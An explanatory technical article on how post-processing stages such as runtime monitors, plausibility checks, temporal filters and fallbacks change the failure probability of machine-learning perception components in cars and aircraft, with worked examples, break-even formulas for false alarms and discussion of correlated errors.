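# Whether post-processing can reduce the failure probability of a machine-learning component in safety-critical systems

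## What is a post-processing stage, and what counts as a failure?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a mathematical function, called a model, to a large set of examples instead of writing rules by hand. It is the usual way to get a computer to recognise objects in camera images. Manufacturers now build such models into cars, aircraft, trains and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure or kill people. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the models' error rates partly to what sensors cannot register, such as a person behind a parked van, and partly to the statistical nature of learning. It concludes that machine-learning perception systems will never be perfect and that designers have to allow for errors.

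A post-processing stage is any step that changes, rejects, combines or overrides a model's output before it is used. The model and its post-processing together form the machine-learning (ML) component.

Suppose a car has a forward camera and a model that draws a box around every pedestrian it detects in each frame. The car brakes when a box lies in its path. The model misses the pedestrian in 1% of the frames that contain one. If the camera takes ten frames per second and each pedestrian is in view for three seconds, 100 crossings produce 3,000 frames, and the model misses the pedestrian in about 30 of them. If those misses are scattered across different crossings, the car brakes for everyone, perhaps a tenth of a second late. But the misses may instead occur in all 30 frames of one crossing, by a man in a dark coat at dusk, and then the car hits him. The model's error rate is 1% in both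 cases, but the car fails at none of the 100 crossings in the first case and at one in the second.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in terms that many safety analyses still use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never become failures, and the paper gives two reasons. The system may contain redundancy, whether intentional or accidental. Or the system may never use the erroneous part of its state, or may overwrite it in time, as when the next camera frame replaces a bad one.

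Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on which part of the system is being considered. If the model misses a pedestrian, the model has failed. For the braking logic, which receives the model's output, the miss is an external fault, and it becomes a failure of the car only if the car does not brake in time. Here, an "error" is a wrong output on a particular occasion. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, car and rail industries, points out that in learning theory the word instead means the distance between the function that training produced and the function it should have produced.

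*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies the older chain to trained models. A cause, such as a gap in the training data or an unsuitable model architecture, leaves the model with an insufficiency, which is a region of inputs that it handles badly. The insufficiency leads to an erroneous output only when a triggering condition occurs in operation, such as a dark coat at dusk. Post-processing comes last, and Burton defines a safety-related failure as a condition in which it has not sufficiently compensated for the erroneous output, so that the ML component can take an unsafe action.

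Under this definition, a model's safety failure rate cannot be determined without knowing what comes after the model and what the car needs from it. Burton's acceptance criterion for a pedestrian detector therefore applies to sequences of images. Within any N consecutive images, the component must detect each pedestrian in the critical range often enough, and place the box accurately enough, to avoid a collision. The engineer has to set N and the tolerances for the particular vehicle.

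Burton then goes through the ways in which such a detector can be wrong, and matches each with a countermeasure in training and another in operation:

| Error | Weakness of the model | Cause | Measure in training | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation to new inputs | Incomplete specification of the task | Balanced training set | None |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence scores | Scores that nobody has calibrated | Rescaling of the scores | None |
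| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately perturbed images | Robustness certificates, which bound the changes that an output can withstand |
| Missed pedestrian | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification of the task | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Reliance on accidental patterns | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Plausibility checks |
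| False detection | Poor generalisation | Conditions that differ from those in training | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The table is an illustration and contains no measured success rates. The last column is the useful part, because it differs from row to row and is empty in two of them. Burton wants engineers to establish separately, for each class of error, the share of errors that the measures in operation detect. Such a share is usually called coverage, and below, coverage means the share of a model's dangerous errors that a check detects and handles in time. A check may have excellent coverage of the errors in one row and no coverage of those in the next.

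### What the stages do

The mildest kind of stage corrects the outputs, and the car still uses all of them. It may smooth the outline of a box, widen the box by a safety margin, or rescale the model's confidence score so that detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Correction doesn't help when the model misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to correct.

Other stages reject outputs. For example, a plausibility check may reject a detected "pedestrian" that has moved thirty metres since the last frame. A runtime monitor raises an alarm when an input or output seems unreliable, for instance because the image is unlike the training data (an out-of-distribution input). Rejection is only useful if the system has a fallback, such as braking, handing over to the driver or using a simpler algorithm. It also causes false alarms, which are rejections of correct outputs.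 The monitor may also be a learned model that makes its own errors. Unfamiliar objects are hard to recognise as unfamiliar because, as the National Academies explain, a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. It can therefore mistake a new kind of object for a familiar one if the two differ only in other features.

A temporal filter combines the current output with earlier ones, by tracking an object from frame to frame or requiring several detections before the car reacts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses such a filter in an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The model outputs yes or no for each image, and the filter confirms a sign if at least six of twelve successive outputs are yes, in any order.

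A voter compares the outputs of several models or channels, such as one that uses camera images and one that uses radar, and passes on the output they agree on. The most drastic stage takes control away from the model. In the running example, this could be a small program that brakes whenever radar measures an obstacle within stopping distance, regardless of what the camera model detects.

Real designs combine several of these stages, and Burton doubts that a single stage will reduce residual failures to an acceptable level. Some errors are best handled outside the ML component, for example by driving more slowly in bad weather. This doesn't modify the model's output, but it makes errors rarer and easier to survive.

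Where the component ends is partly a matter of convention, but the choice affects its reported failure rate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines an "AI/ML constituent" as a bounded collection of hardware and software that includes the model and the pre- and post-processing it needs. Pai likewise counts the post-processing filter as part of the component, whereas an earlier study of the same aircraft system counted it as part of the braking controller. In the earlier study, the component's miss rate is therefore the miss rate per image, while in Pai's it is the rate at which the filter fails to confirm a sign that is there, which should be far smaller.

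### Missed pedestrians and phantom ones

A detector can miss a pedestrian who is there (a false negative) or report one who is not (a false positive). Post-processing handles false positives much better, because a reported pedestrian has a size, position and speed that a stage can test. For example, it can reject a pedestrian who is four metres tall or hovers above the road. When the detector misses a pedestrian, that part of the output is empty, just as it would be if nobody were there.

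To find a missed detection, a stage needs information beyond the model's output for the current frame. Earlier frames are enough if the model detected the person in some of them, because people do not suddenly disappear. They don't help with the man in the dark coat, whom the model never detected. To find him, the stage would need a second sensor or a new analysis of the image, which amounts to repeating the model's task by another method. Burton notes that some false negatives may have no effective countermeasure during operation, and that these are often the errors that matter most for safety.

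Burton concludes that developers should tune the model to miss as few pedestrians as possible, accept some scattered phantoms, and rely on post-processing to filter them out. This seems right, but the filter can also delay or remove detections of real pedestrians. If it requires three detections in a row before the car brakes, it removes a phantom that lasts for one frame, but it also withholds every real pedestrian for the first two frames, or for longer if the model misses the pedestrian in one of the frames.

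False detections can also cause harm. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for a person who isn't there risks being hit from behind. Pai analyses the taxiing aircraft only in situations where a sign is present, and concedes that leaving out false detections makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

### How bad and how often

Safety engineers judge a failure by its severity as well as its probability, and a post-processing stage can change one without the other. Suppose a second check detects the man in the dark coat late, and the car hits him at 20 km/h instead of 50. The number of collisions is the same, but he will probably live. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor ones. A rejection stage with a good fallback is meant to achieve this by giving up some service (the car stops for no reason, or the driver has to take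 over) to avoid a worse outcome. How well this works depends on what fallback is available, since a train can usually stop but an aircraft in flight cannot.

Aviation has the most explicit scale for trading severity against probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the certification of large aeroplanes, sets these levels:

| Severity | Effect on people | Allowable average probability per flight hour |
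|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure means one event in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of uninterrupted flight. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from a target of less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, for all systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can contribute at most a hundredth of that rate.

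In addition to a low enough failure probability, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If a model and its post-processing check both use the same camera image, for example, glare may cause both to fail at once, which is a common-cause failure. Unless the applicant can show that the two fail independently, they count as one protection.

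Hourly failure targets suit functions that run all the time. Emergency braking is needed only on the rare occasions when somebody is in the way. For such functions, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system behaves unsafely on one occasion when it is needed. Multiplying this probability by the number of such occasions per hour gives the hourly failure rate.

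Suppose, for illustration, that a car depends on its pedestrian detector to prevent a fatal collision once in 1,000 hours of driving, and that the detector fails on 1% of those occasions. The result is one death in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA's scale does not apply to cars, but it offers a comparison. The death of one pedestrian would rank as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the post-processing would have to deal with 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. To meet the catastrophic limit of 10⁻⁹, it would have to deal with 9,999 of every 10,000.

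Pai works in the other direction, from the target to the model. Missing a "No Entry" sign counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are also watching for signs and the system is only an extra layer of protection. That sets the target for the warning function as a whole at 10⁻³ per flight hour. The earlier safety assessment had allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, and since an average flight passes two of them, Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. With the six-out-of-twelve filter applied to its output, the model could miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and the component would still meet the target. Pai requires the model to miss it in no more than 10%.

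A model ten times worse than the pedestrian detector would therefore be good enough, partly because the target is so lenient and partly because the calculation treats the twelve images as independent trials. Pai acknowledges that successive video frames are not independent, but defends assuming independence when setting the requirement and insists that engineers must test the finished component on real, correlated sequences.

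### What "deterministic" guarantees

Many post-processing stages are short, fixed rules, which are deterministic: the same input always gives the same output. A trained model that no longer learns is also a fixed function, and Pai points out that it is just as deterministic as the rule. The rule's determinism is therefore not a remedy for the uncertainty of machine learning. Delseny and colleagues contrast learning algorithms, which they call fundamentally stochastic, with classical software, which is essentially deterministic, but chance enters a model through its training, which depends on a sample of examples.

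The 1% in the running example is therefore the proportion of camera frames in real driving that this model always gets wrong, rather than a random chance of error on each frame. Pai likewise defines a model's probability of failure as the sum of the frequencies of all the inputs for which its output is incorrect. Those frequencies are part of the operational profile, the mix of situations that arise in real use. If the car's owner starts to drive mostly at night, the 1% may become 3% even though neither the model nor the check has changed.

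Running the model a second time on the same image doesn't help, because the model gives the same output each time. If the post-processing rule is also deterministic, so is the whole component, and a given sequence of images either always leads to a failure or never does. Pai describes the worst case for the sign detector, in which the model misses the sign in image after image and the filter, working as designed, does not confirm it.

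Determinism is still useful in a check. Engineers can replay an incident and get the same result, a check that passes a test on one input will always pass it on that input, and a rule of a few lines may be simple enough for a mathematical proof. None of this shows that the rule is the right one or that its input is accurate. For example, a rule that brakes for every box within twenty metres can run correctly and still not brake for an object, because the model drew no box around it.

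## How does adding a check change the probability of failure?

Suppose engineers add a check that can reject the pedestrian detector's output, and the car makes an emergency stop whenever that happens. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each encounter with a pedestrian as one occasion on which the model gives a single output, and let it miss the pedestrian on 1% of these occasions. Five quantities then determine how often the whole system fails:

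- p, the probability that the model misses the pedestrian
- c, the check's coverage, which is the share of those misses that it flags early enough for the fallback to act
- r₁, the chance that the fallback fails after such a true alarm, for example because the road is wet
- a, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the check rejects
- r₀, the chance that an unnecessary fallback causes harm, as when a van runs into the back of a car that only needed to slow down

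The system fails if the model misses the pedestrian and the check does not flag the miss, which has probability p(1 − c). It also fails if the check flags the miss but the fallback doesn't prevent the collision (p·c·r₁), or if the model was right and an unnecessary fallback does harm ((1 − p)·a·r₀). No two of these can happen on the same occasion, so the probabilities add up:

P(system fails) = p[(1 − c) + c·r₁] + (1 − p)·a·r₀

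The formula assumes that the car hits every pedestrian the model misses if the check raises no alarm, and that a correct output that passes the check never leads to harm. Pai combines errors in the same way for the taxiing aircraft. The warning can malfunction by failing to alert or by alerting unnecessarily. These malfunctions are mutually exclusive, and both count against the same safety target.

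Suppose the check has 90% coverage and the fallback fails after 5% of true alarms. The table shows what happens in 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian for two such checks, one with few false alarms, most of them harmless, and one with many dangerous false alarms.

| | a = 0.02, r₀ = 0.001 | a = 0.2, r₀ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians the model misses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses that the check does not flag | 100 | 100 |
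| Flagged misses after which the fallback fails | 45 | 45 |
| Unnecessary emergency stops | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| Unnecessary stops that cause harm | 2 | 990 |
| **Failures with the check** | **147** | **1,135** |
| **Failures without the check** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

With few false alarms, the probability of failure falls from 0.01 to about 0.0015. This is a sevenfold improvement, rather than the tenfold one we might expect from 90% coverage, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the fallback. If the fallback fails once in 20 times, even a check with perfect coverage can make the car at most 20 times safer. In the earlier comparison with the FAA's scale, the car had to deal with 99 of every 100 dangerous errors to meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. With this fallback it could deal with at most 95, so the engineers would have to improve the brakes or the stopping distance before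 a better check could bring the car within the limit.

When there are many dangerous false alarms, the probability of failure is about 0.0114, and the car is less safe than it was without the check, even though the check is just as good at finding the model's errors as before.

### The break-even condition

A check prevents failures at the rate p·c·(1 − r₁) and causes them at the rate (1 − p)·a·r₀. It makes no difference to safety when the two are equal:

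p·c·(1 − r₁) = (1 − p)·a·r₀

Solving for a gives the highest false-alarm rate the check can have without increasing the probability of failure, which is p/(1 − p) multiplied by c(1 − r₁)/r₀. If 5% of unnecessary stops cause harm, the limit is about 17%, so the check with a rate of 20% is slightly over it. If only 0.1% cause harm, the limit is above 100%, so the check would reduce failures even if it made the car stop hard for every pedestrian, although passengers would not accept such a car.

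*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on false alarms, with the same factor p/(1 − p), for monitors that interrupt a simulated robot arm and restart its task. In one of its main tests, the robot failed in 13.7% of its attempts, and a monitor raised an alarm in 87.9% of those failures. By the paper's calculation, this monitor would help only if it interrupted less than 1.01% of the successful attempts. It was tuned to interrupt 5% but interrupted 7.25% on new data, and the robot would have finished its tasks more efficiently without it. Even with an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would have been only about 3%.

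These limits are so tight because Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measure losses in time and restarts. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves part of its running time, but stopping one that would have succeeded requires a restart and another attempt. A missed pedestrian is far worse than an unnecessary stop, so a car can usually tolerate more false alarms than the robot. When the same alarms triggered a short recovery manoeuvre as the fallback instead of a restart, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13.

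Engineers can partly choose the false-alarm rate. Many checks compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm above some threshold, and lowering the threshold increases both coverage and false alarms. *Removable Defects* (2026) restates a rule, dating back to Chow's 1957 work, that the best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is relative to a miss. In the pedestrian example, an alarm is worthwhile when q(1 − r₁) exceeds (1 − q)·r₀, where q is the probability that this output is wrong. The car should therefore stop whenever q is above about 0.1% if 0.1% of unnecessary stops cause harm, or above about 5% if 5% do.

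So the check with too many dangerous false alarms may still be useful at a higher threshold, though its coverage would be lower. One threshold will not suit every road, because an emergency stop is much riskier on a motorway than in a street with a 30 km/h limit. *Removable Defects* concludes that a system is badly built if nobody can reset its threshold when the stakes change.

### Why a better model makes a check harder to justify

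If the developers improve the model but leave the check unchanged, the check has fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs that it could wrongly reject. The next table changes only p and keeps the other values that gave the sevenfold improvement.

| Model's miss rate p | Failure probability with the check | Effect of the check | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00147 | 6.8 times safer | 31% |
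| 0.001 | 0.000165 | 6.1 times safer | 4.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000345 | 2.9 times safer | 0.45% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000215 | 2.1 times less safe | 0.045% |

With the check, the probability of failure cannot fall below about a·r₀, which is 0.00002 here, however good the model becomes. The check stops being worthwhile when the model misses fewer than about 23 pedestrians in a million. Engineers have to make false alarms rarer or the fallback gentler to keep the check useful below that rate.

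The last column matters when the fallback is a human. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* argues that because collisions are so rare, most warnings to drivers will be false, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. Drivers dislike false warnings, and if they begin to ignore the alarm, r₁ rises too.

Experiments with other kinds of systems show the same dependence on the failure rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied language models that carry out tasks in several steps while a second model, the critic, predicts failures and interrupts. Given one failing and one successful run, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that one agent answered correctly 64% of the time without interruptions, interrupting it reduced its success rate to 38%. In a household simulation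 where another agent completed only 5.8% of its tasks unaided, interruptions raised the success rate to at most 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues explain both results with a simpler form of the break-even condition. If interruptions rescue a share r of the runs that would have failed and ruin a share d of those that would have succeeded, they help only when the failure rate is above d/(r + d).

They recommend estimating these shares in a trial of 50 tasks before using a critic. That is enough tasks for an agent that fails most of the time. But the camera model would make an average of 0.5 errors in 50 encounters with pedestrians, which is too few to estimate coverage.

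The check may be worth keeping even when the model seems too good to need one, because the engineers may be wrong about p. Suppose they believe the model misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000, but allow a 1% chance that it really misses 1 in 100. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is about 11 in 100,000. Because the formula is linear in p, they can use this average in it, and the check then cuts the probability of failure to about a third instead of doubling it. *Reliability of Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives this reason for monitoring aircraft software. The monitor is redundant if the safety argument for the main software is sound, so its purpose is to protect against a flaw in that argument.

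### False alarms on an empty road

So far the sum covers only encounters with a pedestrian. The check also runs during all the hours when nobody is in the way, and it can trigger an emergency stop at any time.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate risk per unit of time. For a system with a monitor, they multiply the rate of undetected failures by the loss from each failure, multiply the rate of unnecessary alarms by the loss from each alarm, and add the two results. Each rate allows for mechanisms that the system and its monitor share, such as a common sensor. In a related calculation for safety systems that act only on demand, such as reactor shutdown systems, they point out that rare demands reduce the risk from missed shutdowns but not the risk from unnecessary ones.

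In the first section's example, a 1% miss rate led to 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour. A check with 90% coverage and the same fallback prevents 8.55 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. Suppose that one unnecessary emergency stop in 100,000 kills somebody. The whole benefit is then lost if the car makes such a stop every 70 minutes. The camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so this is only one false alarm in about 42,000 frames. A false-alarm rate of 2% per frame would cause 720 emergency stops an hour. A false-alarm rate is meaningless without its unit, because a rate that is harmless per encounter can be far too high per frame.

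Littlewood and Rushby judge that a monitor reduces the risk considerably even with only a modest claim about missed failures, such as a 1-in-1,000 chance that it has any fault that could cause one. They say the claim about unnecessary alarms must be stronger, for example one in a million, unless the consequences of such alarms are mild or tests show that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one.

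Unnecessary fallbacks have hurt people. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the opening document of an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, lists 475 incidents among an estimated 295,000 Honda cars, with three crashes and eight injuries. Dividing three by 475 would not give r₀, because many drivers never report unnecessary braking that causes no harm.

An average value of r₀ can also be misleading. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor classified roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and attributed them to a faulty data connection, but the roll rates were real. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover the aircraft. The same reset might have been only a nuisance in calm flight, but the unusual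 motion that triggered it also made losing the displays so dangerous.

### Coverage is a conditional probability

Coverage is conditional because it includes only cases where this model has made a dangerous error. Other figures that people quote for a check can be quite different from coverage.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the check judges correctly, is the least useful of these measures. The check in the example, with 90% coverage and a 2% false-alarm rate, is right about 97.9% of the time. A check that never raises an alarm has zero coverage but is right 99% of the time, because 99% of the model's outputs are correct.

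A detection rate averaged over all driving conditions is better but can still be badly wrong. Suppose that 90% of encounters happen by day and 10% at dusk. The model misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 8.2% at dusk, which is 1% overall. The engineers test the check on artificial errors with the same 90/10 split between day and dusk. The check finds 98% of them by day and 18% at dusk, which is 90% overall. But 82% of the model's real misses happen at dusk, so the check finds only 32% of all real misses. The probability of failure is about 0.0069 instead of 0.0015, and the check makes the car 1.4 times safer instead of seven times.

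Rushby gives the general formula in the slides *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*. The probability that two channels fail together is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus a covariance, which is positive if both tend to find the same situations difficult. The same applies to a system and its monitor. In the example, multiplying the averages gives 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 undetected misses per encounter. The covariance adds 0.00576, so almost all of the undetected misses come from the shared difficulty with dusk. Rushby notes that the covariance is hard to estimate. (Separate models that vote on an answer have this problem too.)

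The right check therefore depends on the model. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define the ideal monitor in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* as one that rejects exactly the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. A different model gets different inputs wrong, so developers have to measure c again after retraining. They cannot use the rate at which a monitor recognises unfamiliar images in place of c, because a model also makes errors on familiar ones.

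### Expected harm

The formula counts a death and a dented bumper as one failure each. Safety standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity, as Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out. To include severity, multiply each kind of failure by its average harm:

Expected harm = p[(1 − c)·h + c·r₁·h₁] + (1 − p)·a·r₀·h₀

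Here h is the harm when the check does not flag a missed pedestrian, h₁ is the harm when the check flags one but the fallback fails, and h₀ is the harm when an unnecessary fallback goes wrong.

In the earlier example, a late alarm reduced the speed at which the car hit the man in the dark coat from 50 to 20 km/h. If every true alarm comes that late, the fallback never prevents the collision, so r₁ is 1, and the failure probability rises very slightly because of the false alarms. But if a collision at 20 km/h does a tenth of the harm of one at 50 km/h, expected harm, measured in collisions at 50 km/h, falls from 0.01 to 0.0019, a factor of about five.

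Accounting for severity can also reverse the conclusion about whether a check helps. The check with many dangerous false alarms raised failures from 1,000 to 1,135 per 100,000 encounters, but 990 of these were rear-end collisions. If each does a twentieth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, expected harm is again about a fifth of what it was without the check. Engineering alone can't settle whether a twentieth is the right weight, because the check protects pedestrians by putting people in the vehicle behind at risk, and those people haven't agreed to it.

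*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for each monitor, with threats weighted by severity. Safety gain compares the system with and without the monitor on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative value means the monitor made the system less safe. Residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with a model that is always right. Availability cost is the loss of useful service, such as harmless stops that make the car slow and unpleasant. The expected-harm formula omits this loss, so a car that never moves would score very well under it.

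### Operation outside the intended scope

All these sums assume that the car is used in the conditions for which somebody measured p and c. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, drop this assumption. They seek an upper bound on the probability that a component gives a dangerously wrong output without a warning. If s is the share of use outside the intended scope and g the share of such use that the system recognises, the bound is:

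P(unsafe output without warning) ≤ p(1 − s − c) + s(1 − g)

Nobody can test a model on a representative sample of everything outside its scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails there. (Strictly, the first part should be p(1 − s)(1 − c), but with their numbers the difference is less than one in a million.)

Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them without a warning. They require 99.99% confidence in the statistics, so p is an upper limit from testing and c a lower one. The check flags 85 of about 200 misses in the test data, which is over 42%, but they credit it with only 30%. Each further piece of evidence changes the miss rate that the model may have:

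| Evidence included so far | Highest permissible miss rate |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.0015 |
| The check flags 30% of the misses | 0.0021 |
| Satellite positioning recognises most use abroad | 0.0025 |
| 0.1% of the labels in the test data may be wrong | 0.0015 |

The check and the positioning relax the requirement, and the possible labelling errors then cancel the benefit of both.

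Kläs and colleagues leave the response to a warning to the rest of the vehicle, so their calculation has no terms for a fallback that fails or for harmful false alarms. A fallback that fails 5% of the time would hardly change their result. False alarms could matter much more. If the check rejected 2% of correct outputs and 5% of the unnecessary fallbacks caused harm, harmful false alarms alone would use up half of the permitted 0.2%.

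Use outside the detector's operational design domain, such as in a snowstorm, sets another lower limit on the failure probability. If 0.1% of encounters with pedestrians happen outside the domain, the failure probability with the better check rises from about 0.0015 to 0.0025, and no improvement to the model or the check within the domain can bring it below 0.001. Recognising such use would lower this limit, but Kläs and colleagues count only simple methods whose effect they can estimate, such as comparing the car's position with a map. They recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a last line of defence but leave them out of the calculation, because without a representative sample of inputs from outside the domain, nobody can say what share of them a detector would find.

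## Do errors cancel out over successive outputs?

The calculations so far used one model output per encounter. But the pedestrian in the running example is in view for three seconds, during which the model produces 30 outputs that a temporal filter can combine. How much this helps depends mainly on whether an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

### Requiring several detections

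The simplest temporal filter is a k-of-n rule, which reports a pedestrian at a place in the scene if at least k of the last n outputs for that place are detections. The six-of-twelve rule that Pai analyses for the taxiing aircraft is an example.

Suppose the model misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car brakes if the model detected him in any of the last three frames (a one-of-three rule). The rule fails only if the model misses him three times in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But the frames are a tenth of a second apart and look almost the same. If half of all misses are followed by another miss, the probability is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 2,500 times higher with the same miss rate per frame.

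| Chance that a miss repeats in the next frame | Three given frames all missed | Ten given frames all missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.000001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 0.0081 | 0.0039 |

A faster camera barely helps if the cause of the misses lasts for a certain time, as glare does. At 20 frames per second, five frames cover the same fifth of a second as three frames did before. If misses were independent, the chance of a miss in every frame would fall from one in a million to one in ten billion. But frames closer together in time are more alike, so a miss would be followed by another about 71% of the time, and the chance of a miss in every frame would stay at about 0.0025.

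The choice of k has opposite effects on missed and false detections. Suppose the model also reports a nonexistent pedestrian at some spot in 1% of frames. The next table compares three rules over five frames, first with independent errors and then with errors that repeat half the time.

| Rule | Pedestrian not confirmed, independent | Pedestrian not confirmed, repeating | Phantom confirmed, independent | Phantom confirmed, repeating |
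|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0006 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0006 |

The middle rule makes both misses and phantoms a thousand times rarer than in single frames if errors are independent, but only halves them if errors repeat. The lenient rule still protects well against misses but makes phantoms more common than they were without a filter, and the strict rule does the opposite.

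The same calculation shows how important it is to test on real image sequences, as Pai demands. A model that misses the "No Entry" sign in 10% of images meets the per-image requirement. If its misses are independent, the six-of-twelve rule fails to confirm the sign about 5 times in 100,000, a quarter of the target failure rate. If half of the misses repeat, the rule fails about 1.1% of the time, more than 50 times the target rate.

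### Tracking

A k-of-n rule has to know which detections belong to the same pedestrian, who moves between frames. A tracker works this out by estimating each object's position and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which repeats three steps for every frame:

1. Predict. The filter moves the pedestrian forward by his estimated speed and makes the estimate less certain, since he may have sped up or turned.
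2. Compare. The tracker looks for a detection near the predicted position and computes the difference between the two.
3. Correct. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the detection. The fraction is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement.

Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the model measures 21 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The filter moves its estimate 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 of the way from the prediction to the measurement, which gives 20.2 metres. If the model misses the pedestrian in this frame, the filter skips the correction and keeps the prediction, which becomes less certain with each miss. After enough misses, the tracker deletes the object.

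Carrying objects forward in this way bridges short gaps, but it can prolong a false detection. *High-temporal-resolution event-based vehicle detection and tracking* (2022) describes both effects in a system that recovers lost vehicles using a second camera, which registers changes in brightness. Enough noise in that camera's signal could turn a sporadic false detection into a continuous one.

Many trackers also compute the probability that an object exists, and wrongly assuming that errors are independent can make this probability too high or too low. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives the example of a distant car that a laser-based detector loses for three time steps and then finds again. Suppose the tracker initially gives the car a 99.9% probability of existing and assumes a 5% chance of missing a real car at each time step.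 If it treats misses as independent, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5%.

In another of their recordings, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together produced a series of false detections, each with a confidence of about 0.15. By a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats successive detections as independent would assign a 99.8% probability to this object being real. Motro and Ghosh's own tracker also follows suspected phantom objects, and relies on the fact that these rarely move and tend to vanish when the viewing angle changes. On ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles, tracking phantoms in this way raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a weak one. Allowing for persistent misses added at most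 1.3 points.

### Which errors average out

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the flight-software company Daedalean, treats the model as a sensor whose reading is the true value plus an error. Filters usually assume that these errors have a mean of zero, have a known spread, and are uncorrelated over time. Under these assumptions, the Kalman filter is the best linear filter, and if the errors are also normally distributed, it is the best filter of any kind.

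The first assumption is hard to establish. Statistical guarantees from training and testing limit the average size of the errors, but this limit is always above zero, so a systematic error remains possible. If a model places every pedestrian half a metre too far away, averaging a hundred frames will not remove the error. Cima and colleagues want developers to correct such errors through better training data or, failing that, to identify the inputs on which they occur and handle those separately.

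Correlation between errors limits how much averaging can reduce them. Suppose the errors in a pedestrian's measured position have a standard deviation of 30 cm. The average of nine measurements has a standard deviation of 10 cm if their errors are independent, but 22 cm if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, averaging more frames cannot bring it below 21 cm.

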